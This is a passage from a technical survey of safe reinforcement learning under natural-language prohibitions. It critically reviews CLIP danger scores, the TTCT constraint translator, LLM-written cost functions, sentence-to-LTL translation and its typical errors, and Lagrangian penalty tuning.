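$$g = (J_C - d) + \eta_2(\bar{c}_{\text{vlm}} - \tau)$$

and adjusts $\lambda$ according to $g$. $J_C$ is the average collision cost, $d$ the budget of 25, $\bar{c}_{\text{vlm}}$ the average danger score, $\tau$ a reference level of 0.5 and $\eta_2$ a weight of 0.01. With an average score of 0.624, the CLIP term is 0.01 × 0.124 = 0.00124. The gap between the collision cost and the budget had a median size of 15.2, some twelve thousand times larger. When Tetteh and Fleming replayed the logs of 189 training runs with the CLIP term removed, $\lambda$ never changed by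 more than 0.00036.

A larger weight wouldn't have solved the problem, because the formula averages over a whole round of 20,000 steps, which discards their order. Even a detector that went off exactly one second before every crash would contribute the same number as one that went off one second after. This follows from the formula alone, so it would also apply to any future vision model connected in the same way.

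Almost all of the race-track reward of 31.8 in the June paper came from the bonus for matching the good-driving captions. Without the bonus, the same agents earned 0.06. In 950 test episodes with 19 trained agents, including some that never used CLIP, no car completed any of the route's seven stages. A car that barely moves rarely hits a barrier, and the agents that travelled furthest generally had the highest costs.

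### Do the papers conflict?

Tetteh and Fleming's June and September papers disagree on whether CLIP gives advance warning of crashes on the race track. The September evidence is far stronger, because it covers 360 episodes in which the score generally doesn't rise before a crash, while the June evidence is one run in which it does. The papers also draw different conclusions from identical numbers. The final cost on the hardest track was 40.2 with the CLIP term in the formula for $\lambda$ and 40.7 without it. In June, Tetteh and Fleming called this a small but consistent improvement. By September, they had run a significance test on the three training runs per version and found no evidence of any effect.

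The driving results are harder to reconcile. These are the shares of catastrophic episodes without and with CLIP:

| Setting | June | September |
|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive, easy | 30% → 35% | 14.0% → 32.7% |
| MetaDrive, medium | 41% → 26% | 26.0% → 28.0% |
| MetaDrive, hard | 33% → 31% | 31.6% → 19.4% |
| Bullet (a car among puddles) | 7.5% → 5.0% | 13.2% → 12.7% |

The gain at the medium level, the best result in June, has disappeared, and a gain has appeared at the hard level, where there was none before. At the easy level, CLIP now looks harmful. Between the two evaluations, Tetteh and Fleming fixed the traffic, started a fresh simulator for every episode and tested more episodes, partly with newly trained agents, so they can't say which change caused the different results. They also found that the test roads, which the June paper had presented as held out from training, weren't new to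 the agents. MetaDrive divides the requested road number by the size of its pool and uses the remainder, so with a pool of 10,000 roads, a request for road 10,000 returns road 0, which belongs to the training pool.

In June, Tetteh and Fleming attributed the pattern across difficulty levels to what the camera could see. They said merging traffic at the medium level gave several steps of warning, while on empty roads a forward-facing camera rarely showed a collision before impact. That explanation no longer applies because the pattern has reversed. It also assumed a forward-facing camera, but according to the September paper, CLIP received images of the road from above.

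Some evidence supports the gain at the hard level. It appeared in nine of ten matched training runs, and the 95% interval for the change, from −21.8 to −3.2 percentage points, excludes zero. But two sets of runs with the same settings differed by 8.2 points at this level, so the size of the gain is very uncertain. Some of the gain may also come from inactivity, since 28.6% of episodes with CLIP had no cost and almost no reward, compared with 5.2% without it.

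The CLIP term barely changed the penalty, which leaves the bonus as the remaining explanation for the gain. Tetteh and Fleming tried three sets of captions at the hard level, including a generic pair that contrasts safe driving with "an unsafe situation". The catastrophe rates were 19.4%, 22.2% and 20.4%, compared with 31.6% without CLIP. The generic captions did not do noticeably worse than the others, which suggests that the improvement didn't depend on CLIP matching a specific danger to a specific description.

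The bonus in MetaDrive may also be close to a fixed amount for each step, as it was on the race track, where three different training methods collected between 63.5 and 63.6 points per episode. A fixed bonus would reward a car for making the episode last, however it drives, and a slow car in heavy traffic probably has fewer accidents. An early warning in MetaDrive remains possible too, because lead time was measured only on the race track. Training the hard-level agents with a constant bonus and no vision model would be a simple way to test whether the images matter.

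## Prohibitions that depend on what happened before

Some prohibitions depend on what the agent has already done. A single camera frame can show that a car is close to a barrier, but not how many barriers the car has already hit. Similarly, "Don't touch lava after you touch grass" forbids a character to stand on lava only if it has already touched grass, even if the maze looks the same in both cases. A cost function $C^x(s,a)$ takes only the present state and action, so it returns the same number in both cases and is wrong in one of them.

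Dong and colleagues built a system for prohibitions that depend on earlier events. In one of their examples, a video game character has 10 hit points (HP), a measure of remaining health, and loses 3 each time it touches lava. The instruction is not to die. Three touches leave the character with 1 HP, and a fourth would take it to −2, breaking the prohibition. "Don't touch lava more than three times" would forbid the same runs, but here the limit has to be calculated from the starting HP and the damage per touch. With 9 HP, the third touch would be fatal.

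### What the agent has to remember

For the grass sentence, the agent only needs to remember whether it has touched grass yet. For the HP sentence, it needs to know how many points it has left. This is a running count like the one in POLCO's budget mask, and *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it for cost budgets in general as the budget minus all costs so far. Once a programmer adds this number to the state, the agent again needs only the present state, because the rule becomes "don't touch lava when you have 3 HP or less".

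This works if the programmer knows the sentence in advance. But another of Dong and colleagues' examples forbids staying in a gas area for more than five minutes, and enforcing that requires a clock. A system that accepts any sentence can't have the right counter ready for each one. Yang and colleagues gave POLCO a memory layer, but only for sequential prohibitions. Temporal logic can express an order of events exactly, but someone must first translate the sentence into it.

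Dong and colleagues therefore let the cost depend on everything that has happened so far. They write it as $C(s_t,a_t,y,\tau_t)$, where $y$ is the sentence and $\tau_t$ is the trajectory up to step $t$. Much of the field keeps to a simpler cost that depends only on the present state and action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), for instance, uses this simpler form, although it learns both the cost function and the budget.

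### Matching a run to the sentences it breaks

The Trajectory-level Textual Constraints Translator (TTCT) learns from pairs, each consisting of a trajectory and a written constraint that it violates. Each trajectory ends at step $T$, where the violation happens.

A network called the trajectory encoder goes through the states and actions in order and produces an embedding $H_t$ at every step. It can use only what has happened up to that step, so $H_t$ is a summary of the run so far, and the fourth touch of lava can have a different embedding from the first. BERT, a language model from 2018, turns the sentence into an embedding $L$. The match between the two is

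$$\text{sim}_t(\tau,y) = e^{\alpha}\cos(H_t,L),$$

where training adjusts $\alpha$ to set the scale. Lou and colleagues' detector needed a program that described each state in words, whereas the trajectory encoder works directly on the observations.

Training uses batches of $N$ pairs. For a trajectory $\tau$, the program converts the matches with all $N$ sentences into shares that add up to 1:

$$p_i(\tau) = \frac{\exp(\text{sim}_T(\tau,y_i))}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\text{sim}_T(\tau,y_j))}.$$

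It then compares these with target shares $q$, which favour the sentences that the trajectory really broke. There can be several, since a run that goes from water to lava breaks both "do not touch lava" and "after stepping on water, do not touch lava". The program makes the same comparison in the other direction, from each sentence to all $N$ trajectories. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{MC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\text{KL}(p^{\tau\to y},q^{\tau\to y}) + \text{KL}(p^{y\to\tau},q^{y\to\tau})\right],$$

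where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of shares is from another.

This loss uses only the embedding at the last step. An encoder could satisfy it and still produce a strong match as soon as the character first touches lava. Dong and colleagues therefore add a loss that compares the steps within one trajectory. If $p_t$ is step $t$'s share of the match, calculated in the same way over the $T$ steps, this loss is

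$$\mathcal{L}_{WT} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\log(1-p_t) + \log p_T\right)\right].$$

For a run of three steps with shares of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the loss is 0.32. If training moves the shares to 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9, the loss falls to 0.07. The match should then appear at the violating step and not before. When the trained system follows a new run, it reports a violation once the match reaches a threshold $\beta$.

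### Spreading a single cost over earlier steps

Even a perfect detector gives the agent little to learn from. In the HP example, it returns 0 at the first three touches and 1 at the fourth, so the agent needs many runs to learn that the earlier touches mattered. Researchers call such a signal "sparse" because it is zero at almost every step, and they call the problem of working out which earlier steps contributed to the violation "credit assignment".

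TTCT has a cost-assignment layer that gives every step before the violation a cost of its own. It weights the summary $H_t$ by its match with the sentence and combines the result with the sentence's embedding:

$$H_t^* = \sigma(\text{sim}_t)\,H_t, \qquad \hat{c}_t = \sigma\big(F^c(H_t^*,L)\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $F^c$ is a small network. Another small network, $F^e$, predicts a total cost for the episode from the sentence alone, $\hat{C}(y) = \sigma(F^e(L))$. Training pushes the step costs to add up to that total:

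$$\mathcal{L}_{CA} = \mathbb{E}\left[\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\hat{c}_t - \hat{C}(y)\Big)^2\right].$$

Both terms in this difference are predictions, and the formula compares neither with a real cost. The loss would be close to zero if both networks always predicted values near zero. Any sensible pattern in the step costs must therefore come from the embeddings, which the other two losses have trained on real violations.

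Dong and colleagues show the costs for three runs. Under a sentence that allows eight touches of lava, the cost is nearly 0 on plain floor, higher on lava, and highest at the eighth and last allowed touch. Under "After you touch lava, don't step on grass!", touching lava has a fairly high cost, and some steps across plain floor towards the grass have small costs that rise along the way. In a run with 20 HP, stepping on lava (3 HP) has a higher cost than stepping on grass (2 HP). Dong and colleagues take this as a sign that the layer distinguishes the two dangers, but the lava also came later in the run, and the costs rise as the character gets closer to dying.

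The agent trains on a combination of the verdict and the step costs:

$$\hat{c} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \text{sim}_t \ge \beta \\ \hat{c}_t & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This cost penalises actions that the sentence allows. With 10 HP, three touches of lava are allowed, but each one now adds to the total. This is intentional, but the total no longer counts violations, so a designer can't set the budget to the number of violations they would accept.

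The policy also needs a memory, so at each step it receives the current observation, the sentence's embedding and the summary of the run up to the previous step. These embeddings come from separate copies of the encoders that keep learning along with the policy, while the copies that calculate the cost stay fixed.

### Results

Dong and colleagues used over 200 prohibitions in four categories. Three of the categories resemble the three kinds of rule in HazardWorld. The fourth, which they call mathematical, contains the HP sentences, including some in which water restores a point. They tested agents on a 12 by 12 version of the grid and on a task where a simulated robot has to reach a goal among vases and hazards. An episode ended at the first violation, which had a cost of 1, so the average cost is the share of episodes in which the agent broke the prohibition.

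They combined three constrained training algorithms with a hand-written cost, with the full TTCT, and with TTCT minus the cost-assignment layer. These are the shares of episodes with a violation:

| Task and algorithm | Hand-written cost | TTCT | TTCT without assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, PPO-Lagrangian | 61% | 28% | 56% |
| Grid, CPPO-PID | 40% | 28% | 52% |
| Grid, FOCOPS | 58% | 48% | 43% |
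| Robot, PPO-Lagrangian | 26% | 19% | 35% |
| Robot, CPPO-PID | 35% | 11% | 29% |
| Robot, FOCOPS | 41% | 10% | 23% |

The full TTCT beat the hand-written cost in all six rows, and its agents earned about the same reward or more. The paper's claim of violation rates "up to 4.0x" lower seems to come from the last row, which is weak evidence. A robot trained for reward alone broke the prohibition in 32% of episodes, so the hand-written cost apparently did nothing useful there. The TTCT robot in that row earned an average reward of only 0.02, so it may have avoided violations partly by doing almost none of its task. The CPPO-PID robot is better evidence because its violations fell from 35% to 11% while its reward stayed about the same (0.35 and 0.36).

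Without the assignment layer, TTCT did roughly as well as the hand-written cost, better in four rows and worse in two. So most of the advantage comes from spreading the cost over earlier steps. The exception is FOCOPS on the grid, where the version without the layer had fewer violations but earned about half as much reward (0.79 compared with 1.52).

### Was the comparison fair?

An imperfect copy of a cost function can train a better agent than the original because the copy gives the agent a signal at the third touch of lava, or the first, while the original gives one only at the fourth. But Dong and colleagues wrote the original to be sparse. For the HP sentence, a programmer could assign a cost of 3 to every touch and set a budget of 9, which would penalise each touch immediately (though a budget still limits only the average). For the grass sentence, a small cost for touching grass might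 work similarly. Dong and colleagues didn't test hand-written costs of this kind, so they have shown only that TTCT does better than a cost that arrives once, at the end.

A bigger limitation is that a program wrote the sentences. An agent moving at random produced the trajectories, and the program analysed each one and filled in a template to describe a prohibition. Somebody therefore had to program what counts as a fourth touch of lava, much as somebody had to write the rules behind POLCO's masks. Dong and colleagues split the resulting pairs at random, using 80% for training and 20% for testing. With only a couple of hundred sentences, nearly all of those in the test pairs must also have appeared in training, paired with other trajectories. The test therefore measures whether TTCT recognises new violations of familiar sentences, and gives little evidence of whether it could do the arithmetic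 for a number of hit points absent from its training data.

On that test, Dong and colleagues report a recall of 98%, a precision of 81% and an accuracy of 98%. These figures imply that about 8% of the pairs were violations, so a detector that reported nothing would have been about 92% accurate. The precision is more informative than the accuracy because it shows that roughly one report in five was a false alarm.

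Violations did not come close to zero either, as Dong and colleagues acknowledge. On the grid, even the best agents broke the prohibition in more than a quarter of their episodes. A violation ended the episode and forfeited all remaining reward, so any agent already had some reason to obey.

### Learning from verdicts on whole runs

Dong and colleagues believed they were the first to apply credit assignment to safe reinforcement learning. Earlier that year, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (Low and Kumar, 2024) had described a similar idea that did not involve language. Its model learns from trajectories labelled safe or unsafe and splits each label into a score for each step. One of the paper's rules requires a walking robot to keep its average speed over the last 50 steps below a limit.

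Low and Kumar also tested whether the policy needs a memory, or only the model that judges it. Policies with a summary of the past did better in three tasks, but policies without one did decently in almost all. Their explanation is that the present state can be a clue to the past. For example, a robot that is moving fast now was probably moving fast a moment ago. Memory would presumably matter more for the HP sentence, because a character with 1 HP may look exactly like one with 10.

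Later work seems to have developed the assignment of costs more than the use of sentences. Low, Gong and Kumar (2025), in *TraCeS*, need no prohibition in words, no cost function and no budget, only a verdict on whether a run, or the first part of one, was acceptable. Their model estimates the probability that the run has not yet broken the rule, and breaks it down into one factor per step:

$$\hat{P}(\text{no violation by step } t) = \prod_{k=0}^{t}\hat{P}_k^{\Delta}, \qquad \tilde{C}_t = -\log \hat{P}_t^{\Delta}.$$

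If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.45 at some step, that step's factor is 0.5 and its cost $\tilde{C}_t$ is 0.69. If the probability doesn't change, the cost is 0. Unlike TTCT's step costs, these must have a total that fits the labels. The model also trains on new labels as the policy changes, whereas TTCT's detector learns from random behaviour and then stays fixed.

TraCeS kept the average cost under the limit of 25 in all eight simulated tasks. PPO-Lagrangian, trained on the true cost, exceeded the limit in three tasks but earned more reward than TraCeS in seven. The advantage of a learned cost was less clear in these tasks because the true cost was available at every step, so the learned cost didn't have to make up for sparse information. Low and colleagues warn that their step costs are useful substitutes for training but don't recover the true cost. The simulator supplied thousands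 of labels for each task, though a small trial with a human labeller used only 100 runs for each repetition.

Low and Kumar's model and TTCT both compress the past into a fixed-length list of numbers. In Dong and colleagues' tests, detection got slightly worse once trajectories passed a certain length, and their encoder handled at most 200 steps. An assistant tidying a disk could easily issue thousands of commands. A plain log of where each file started would be more dependable than a learned summary for detecting when the assistant moves a file into the folder and then deletes it.

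## Translating a prohibition into code or a logical formula

Another advantage of a log of where each file started over a learned summary is that a person can read both the log and the program that checks it. Programmers used to have to write such a program for every prohibition. A language model can now draft one from the everyday-language prohibition, as ordinary code or a logical formula, and a person can correct the draft before any agent trains on it.

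### A cost function written by a language model

Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, used a language model because they had almost no examples of violations. They trained simulated robots only on recordings of safe behaviour, such as a supervisor would produce by stopping the robot whenever it came near an obstacle. A sentence can state what the robot must avoid, which these recordings don't show.

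The prompt has three parts. The cost description states the prohibition, for example that it is unsafe for a robot pushing a box to be within 0.3 metres of a hazard or to touch a pillar. The observation description explains the numbers the robot receives, for example that an object $d$ metres away gives a radar reading of $(3-d)/3$. The instruction is for the model to write a Python function that returns 1 for an unsafe observation and 0 for a safe one, and to be "a little more conservative" so that near misses also count as unsafe.

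A robot rolling towards a pillar may be unable to stop in time even though it has not yet broken a rule. To find such states, Xue and colleagues train a second model to predict the robot's movements, use it to continue the recorded runs, and label the predicted states with the cost function. The predictions get worse with every step, so the extra caution helps by making the unsafe zone begin early.

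A program then tests the function on data. It must flag all of 100 recorded violations, and it must also flag between 10% and 30% of the safe observations. If it fails, the language model receives the result in a sentence and tries again. For the box-pushing robot, this took three versions:

| Version | Unsafe distance from a hazard | Unsafe distance from a pillar | Safe observations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
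| 1 | 0.30 m | 0.45 m | 2% |
| 2 | 0.60 m | 0.75 m | 40% |
| 3 (final) | 0.45 m | 0.60 m | not stated |

Anyone who reads the final function can see that it keeps the robot 45 centimetres from hazards, although the description specified 30. They could not see this discrepancy by looking at an embedding.

The tests also exposed an error that would not have been found by reading the function. A walking robot had to stay below a speed of 2.3415. The first function had a safety margin of 5% and matched the description perfectly, but it missed 2 of the 100 violations. The robot observes its speed only at the end of each step, and it had evidently moved faster during the step. A margin of 10% still missed one violation, and the final version used 15%.

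Xue and colleagues added their method to three existing training methods and tested the combinations on 17 simulated tasks. The best combination was safe in 15 of them, whereas the same training method alone was safe in none. However, the robots' average reward fell from 0.50 to 0.14. The standard for "safe" is also loose, because the threshold seems to allow an average cost of up to 10 per episode. The language model accounts for only part of the improvement, since safety dropped a lot when the researchers removed the model that predicts movements. Safety also dropped when they left out the request for caution or the tests on data.

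The descriptions were already precise, so the language model had to convert metres into radar readings but never had to decide what "too close" means. The tests also need 100 recorded violations, which are cheap in a simulator and could be very expensive elsewhere. For the folder sentence, a designer could stage them on a disposable disk. They would be worth having, because a language model could easily write something like this:

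```
def cost(action, target, folder):
    if action == "delete" and not target.startswith(folder):
        return 1
    return 0
```

If the folder is `/home/ann/photos`, the function also allows the agent to delete everything in `/home/ann/photos-2019`, because that path begins with the same characters. It misses the photos behind a link too. The function looks right, though a careful reader may spot both faults. A test finds the first one only if it includes a neighbouring folder with a similar name.

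### Always, not and until

Code can express any rule a computer can check, which makes it hard to be sure what a long piece of code does. Temporal logic is much more limited. A formula in linear temporal logic, the most common kind, consists of atomic conditions, which are true or false at each step, and a few operators that combine them:

- $\neg p$ ("not") is true at a step if $p$ is false there.
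- $\Box p$ ("always") is true if $p$ holds now and at every later step.
- $p\ \mathcal{U}\ q$ ("until") is true if $q$ holds now or at some later step, and $p$ holds at every step before that.

"Don't step on the lava" becomes $\Box \neg \textit{lava}$, where the atomic condition *lava* is true whenever the character stands on a lava tile.

"Do not visit the lava before visiting the water" needs a second condition, *water*. The obvious translation is $\neg \textit{lava}\ \mathcal{U}\ \textit{water}$, but it is wrong. "Until" requires the water to come eventually, so a character that spends the whole run on grass breaks the formula. The prohibition has turned into an instruction to go to the water. Logicians have a weaker operator for this case, written $\mathcal{W}$, which also accepts runs in which $q$ never happens:

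$$p\ \mathcal{W}\ q \;=\; (p\ \mathcal{U}\ q) \lor \Box p,$$

where $\lor$ means "or". The right translation is $\neg \textit{lava}\ \mathcal{W}\ \textit{water}$. On a grid where no tile is both lava and water, it forbids exactly the same runs as the sum and product that Yang and colleagues wrote for this sentence, and it is a good deal easier to read.

The folder sentence seems to translate to $\Box \neg(\textit{delete} \land \textit{outside})$, where $\land$ means "and". But if an agent deletes a file in the folder while it has another file open elsewhere, both conditions could be true at once, and the formula would be violated. This logic cannot express that both conditions must concern the same file. It is safer to use one atomic condition, *deletes_outside*, which is true when the present command deletes at least one file outside the folder, and write $\Box \neg \textit{deletes\_outside}$.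 This formula is certainly correct, but only because it leaves all the difficult questions, including those about the links and the trash, to the definition of the atomic condition.

A standard program can convert such a formula into a small state machine that tracks whatever the rule depends on. For the rule about lava and water, it only has to record whether the character has touched water yet. The formula determines exactly what to track, whereas Dong and colleagues' trajectory encoder had to learn this from examples. The state machine can then serve as a cost or as a shield.

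### Who decides whether a condition is true?

The machine still needs a labelling function, a program that takes a state and lists the atomic conditions that are true in it. Without one, an agent cannot interpret a formula, just as a person who has never heard the word "dax" cannot follow an order to fetch one. Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, note that nearly all work on deep reinforcement learning with formal languages uses a hand-made labelling function that reads the answers from the simulator. They instead train the labelling function on trajectories in which each step is labelled with the conditions that hold there. Once an agent can recognise red things and triangles, it can evaluate any formula about them, including combinations absent from the training data.

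In *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a language model picks out the forbidden things in the user's sentence, such as *plant* and *printer* in "We need to be careful not to bump into any plants and printers". A program then looks up every atomic condition that involves them and puts these conditions in a "limitation set". If any of the conditions is true after an action, the agent receives a penalty and the episode ends. In effect, every prohibition becomes the same formula, "never any of these", with a list that the language model fills in.

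They tested the system in a small simulated office and in the first room of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where they added a blue stone and the sentence "Do not touch the stone." The agent touched the stone more and more often for about the first 700,000 training steps, and had stopped by about 1.5 million. The atomic conditions supplied the meaning of the sentence, but the agent still learned to obey it by touching the stone. A limitation set also can't express order or exceptions, so it can't represent the lava-before-water sentence.

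### From sentence to formula

Translators have produced full formulas since at least 2023. nl2spec (2023) has a language model translate fragments of the sentence first and shows these partial translations to the user, who can edit them. Lang2LTL (2023) finds each phrase that names a place, matches it to an atomic condition, and replaces the phrase with a placeholder. The language model then only has to translate a pattern such as "avoid A until B".

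Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ConformalNL2LTL*, build the formula piece by piece and use conformal prediction, the method behind KnowNo's questions, to decide when the translator needs help. The user supplies the sentence, a list of the robot's skills and a success rate $1-\alpha$, and the program repeats these steps:

1. It shows a language model the sentence and the formula so far, and asks ten times for the next piece, which is either an operator or an atomic condition.
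2. It throws out badly formed answers and merges synonyms such as "box" and "package". The share of the remaining answers that agree on a piece is that piece's score.
3. It keeps every piece that scores at least $1-\bar{q}$. If only one is left, it adds this piece to the formula.
4. If several are left, it puts the same question to a second language model and keeps the pieces that both models' lists contain. If there is still more than one, the user chooses.
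5. If nothing is left, or the user sees that the right piece is missing, the translation stops and counts as a failure. Otherwise the steps repeat until the chosen piece is an end mark.

The researchers set the threshold $\bar{q}$ in the same way as KnowNo's, using 200 sentences with known translations. Each sentence counts with the lowest score that either model gave to a correct piece at any step. The guarantee is

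$$P(\phi \equiv \xi) \ge 1-\alpha,$$

which means that the formula $\phi$ and the sentence $\xi$ permit exactly the same plans in at least that share of cases.

Like KnowNo's guarantee, it assumes familiar kinds of input and a user who answers correctly. Sundarsingh and colleagues calibrated the system on delivery tasks and then also tried it on other kinds of task, such as answering questions and relaying messages:

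| Promised success rate | Delivery tasks | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% | 79.5% |
| 97% | 96.8% | 80.5% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 84.5% |

On deliveries, the system needed the user's input on at most 4% of the sentences, compared with up to 36.5% without a second language model. But those questions may be hard to answer, because choosing between two logical operators requires some knowledge of logic, which most people who type everyday prohibitions don't have.

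Correctness also depends on how whoever wrote the reference translations read each sentence. One test sentence begins "Avoid going to region 5 until you reach street 4" and then includes a delivery to be made "while" the robot does this. It has two reasonable translations, and the researchers counted one as an error. They acknowledge that the guarantee does not cover a user who reads such sentences differently. It also does not cover the labelling function, which can be wrong about where region 5 is.

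Success rates from different tests are hardly comparable. On 182 of the delivery sentences, the same system without calibrated help got 87.4% right. Lang2LTL got 82.9% and nl2spec 73.2%, though nl2spec was tested without the user's edits, its main feature. On the harder sentences of *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), Lang2LTL got 2.1% right. GPT-4o, the main model in the 87.4% result, got 14.7% with five worked examples, and the paper's own system got 27.8%. Those sentences had nested time conditions, and the translator had to use a given list of atomic conditions, which the language models often did not do.

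Newer models seem to do better. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) tested six of them, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 15 requirements from real software documents and judged the results good enough for practical use as a first draft. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) found that translation succeeds less often as the formula gets larger and its time operators more deeply nested, and that the length of the original sentence predicts success less reliably.

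### Typical faults

A "not" with the wrong scope is easy to overlook because the formula contains all the right parts. In $\neg \textit{lava}\ \mathcal{W}\ \textit{water}$, the "not" applies to *lava* alone. The bracketed version, $\neg(\textit{lava}\ \mathcal{W}\ \textit{water})$, forbids only runs in which the character stays on lava until it reaches water. A character that starts on grass satisfies this formula at the first step and can then walk anywhere. Most of the mistakes that Sundarsingh and colleagues saw were misplaced brackets. For "Go to monument 3, take a picture and stay there", one formula required the robot to be at the monument from the beginning.

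Translation can also make an avoidance clause cover the wrong period of time. In *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026), ChatGPT produced 14 formulas for five ambiguous sentences, 11 of which matched a legitimate reading. Most of the failures had a time condition in the wrong place. Training on similar sentences helps with simpler errors. In *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026), it made dropped or added negations rare, but the models still had trouble with scope.

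A translator may also read "before" as "immediately before". The result is $\Box \neg(\textit{lava} \land \bigcirc \textit{water})$, where $\bigcirc p$ means that $p$ holds at the next step. This formula forbids lava only when water comes at the next step, so a character can step on lava, then grass, then water without breaking the rule.

When a translation omits a condition, the effect depends on the condition's role in the sentence. Omitting the water from the lava-before-water sentence leaves $\Box \neg \textit{lava}$, which is too strict but safe. If the box-pushing robot's cost function omits the pillars, the robot can hit them without penalty.

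Finally, a formula can be a perfect translation and still be useless because no sensor can detect one of its conditions. "Don't delete files that anyone still needs" becomes $\Box \neg \textit{deletes\_needed}$, but nobody can write a program to decide when *deletes_needed* is true. The walking robot's speed within a step is a milder case, because a margin made up for the missing measurement.

A related fault is to use a listed condition that means something else. Sundarsingh and colleagues translate "Never pick up crate 8" as $\Box \neg \textit{crate\_8}$. Under their naming rules, *crate_8* is true when the robot is near the crate, and picking it up would be *p_crate_8*. This may be a misprint, but a robot that followed the printed formula would have to stay away from the crate altogether.

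### Translating back, and trying it out

Most users can't check a formula unless it is translated back into English. For example, $\Box \neg(\textit{lava} \land \bigcirc \textit{water})$ becomes "never step on lava right before stepping on water", and a user can see from the word "right" that the formula mistakenly applies only when water is the very next step.

*SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) automates the comparison. One language model translates the formula back into English, and another scores how well the result agrees with the original sentence. The system also translates the original several times and measures how often the formulas are equivalent. If the combined score is too poor, it rejects the sentence and returns no formula. How well the back-translation score separates right from wrong formulas varies a great deal. Its AUC was 0.87 for one translator but only 0.63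 for GPT-5.2, which was working in a different logic (0.5 is chance). The system guarantees a limit on the error rate, but that rate is calculated over all sentences, including the ones it rejects. If the limit is 5% and the system accepts half of the sentences, as many as 10% of the accepted formulas may be wrong.

Language models can make mistakes both when they translate a formula back into English and when they judge whether a translation is faithful. A model translating a formula might leave out the word "right" because the sentence sounds more natural without it. In the work on strategic specifications, the strongest commercial models were the worst judges because they rejected too many faithful paraphrases. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) instead derives the English precisely from the structure of the formula and lets the user compare it with what they meant. The resulting wording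 may be stiff, but it is less likely to hide an error.

The other check is to run the formula on a few short trajectories and ask the user which ones should be allowed. Three are enough to expose all the faulty versions of the lava-before-water sentence:

| Formula | grass, grass, grass | grass, lava, grass, water | water, grass, lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\neg \textit{lava}\ \mathcal{W}\ \textit{water}$ (correct) | allowed | forbidden | allowed |
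| $\neg \textit{lava}\ \mathcal{U}\ \textit{water}$ | **forbidden** | forbidden | allowed |
| $\neg(\textit{lava}\ \mathcal{W}\ \textit{water})$ | allowed | **allowed** | **forbidden** |
| $\Box \neg(\textit{lava} \land \bigcirc \textit{water})$ | allowed | **allowed** | allowed |
| $\Box \neg \textit{lava}$ | allowed | forbidden | **forbidden** |

The verdicts in bold are wrong. A user can notice these errors without knowing formal logic, and a program can search for runs on which two candidate formulas disagree, so that the user has to judge only those runs.

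Trajectories written as lists of words test the formula but not the labelling function. Testing whether *lava* is true at the right moments requires running the check on real observations, as Xue and colleagues did with their 100 violations. The expected answers need checking too. *ReasonSTL* (2026) reports cases where the translator was right and the reference formula was wrong, even after several rounds of validating the test set.

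### What has no atomic condition

A formula, like the programs that describe states in words, can cover only the conditions somebody has listed. A translator that has only *lava*, *water* and *grass* can't express "don't frighten the other character". It should report this and stop, but a bad translator invents a condition, as the general-purpose models in *NeuroNL2LTL* often did, or uses the closest one on the list. A program can catch an invented name by comparing it with the list, but this check misses a listed condition used in the wrong place.

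The detectors that compare embeddings return a verdict on any sentence, but no one can tell from the numbers whether the verdict makes sense. The gaps in a formula are at least visible before the agent starts. A formula or short program is a poor choice for "don't be a nuisance", but it is the better choice for a prohibition such as the folder sentence, where a single breach may be permanent and the file system provides the necessary facts.

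A designer can extend the list by training a classifier for a new condition, as Li and colleagues do, but this again requires labelled examples. The unreadable part also remains, now inside the classifier. Anyone can read $\Box \neg \textit{frightened}$, but whether the agent obeys it in the intended sense depends on which characters a neural network classifies as frightened.

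## Training the agent against the cost

A formula about lava, a program that checks file paths and a neural network that recognises frightened characters all produce a cost for each step of a run. The next step is to train a policy to collect as much reward as it can while keeping its average cost within the budget $d$. The usual methods are the Lagrangian method, which adjusts a penalty, and projection, which corrects the policy directly.

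### Adjusting the penalty

The Lagrangian method trains the policy to maximise

$$J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big),$$

where the multiplier $\lambda$ is the penalty for each unit of cost. After each round of training, the program compares the average cost of the latest episodes, $\hat{J}_C$, with the budget and changes the penalty:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{J}_C - d)\big).$$

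The penalty $\lambda$ rises while the agent is over budget and falls while it is under, at a speed that depends on the step size $\eta$. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes $\lambda$ as a learned price of violation.

Suppose the key is worth 3 points and lies behind one tile of lava, the budget is 0, the step size is 0.5 and the penalty starts at 0. The agent crosses the lava in every episode, so the penalty rises by 0.5 per round. After seven rounds it is 3.5, which is more than the key is worth. If somebody then makes the key worth 10 points and training continues, the agent keeps stepping on the lava for another 14 rounds, until the penalty passes 10. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that the proofs that this method works assume the penalty changes more slowly than the policy. Many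 policies may therefore break the rule before the penalty takes full effect.

The penalty also tends to overshoot, because it keeps rising as long as the cost is over budget, even if the cost is already falling fast. The agent then becomes overcautious, the penalty slowly falls, and the violations return. Stooke and colleagues saw such cycles throughout training in a simulated robot task. They added two terms to the penalty update, one based on the current excess and one based on how fast the cost is changing, and the swings shrank. This is the CPPO-PID algorithm in Dong and colleagues' comparison, where it did not always do better than the plain Lagrangian method.

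### Correcting the policy

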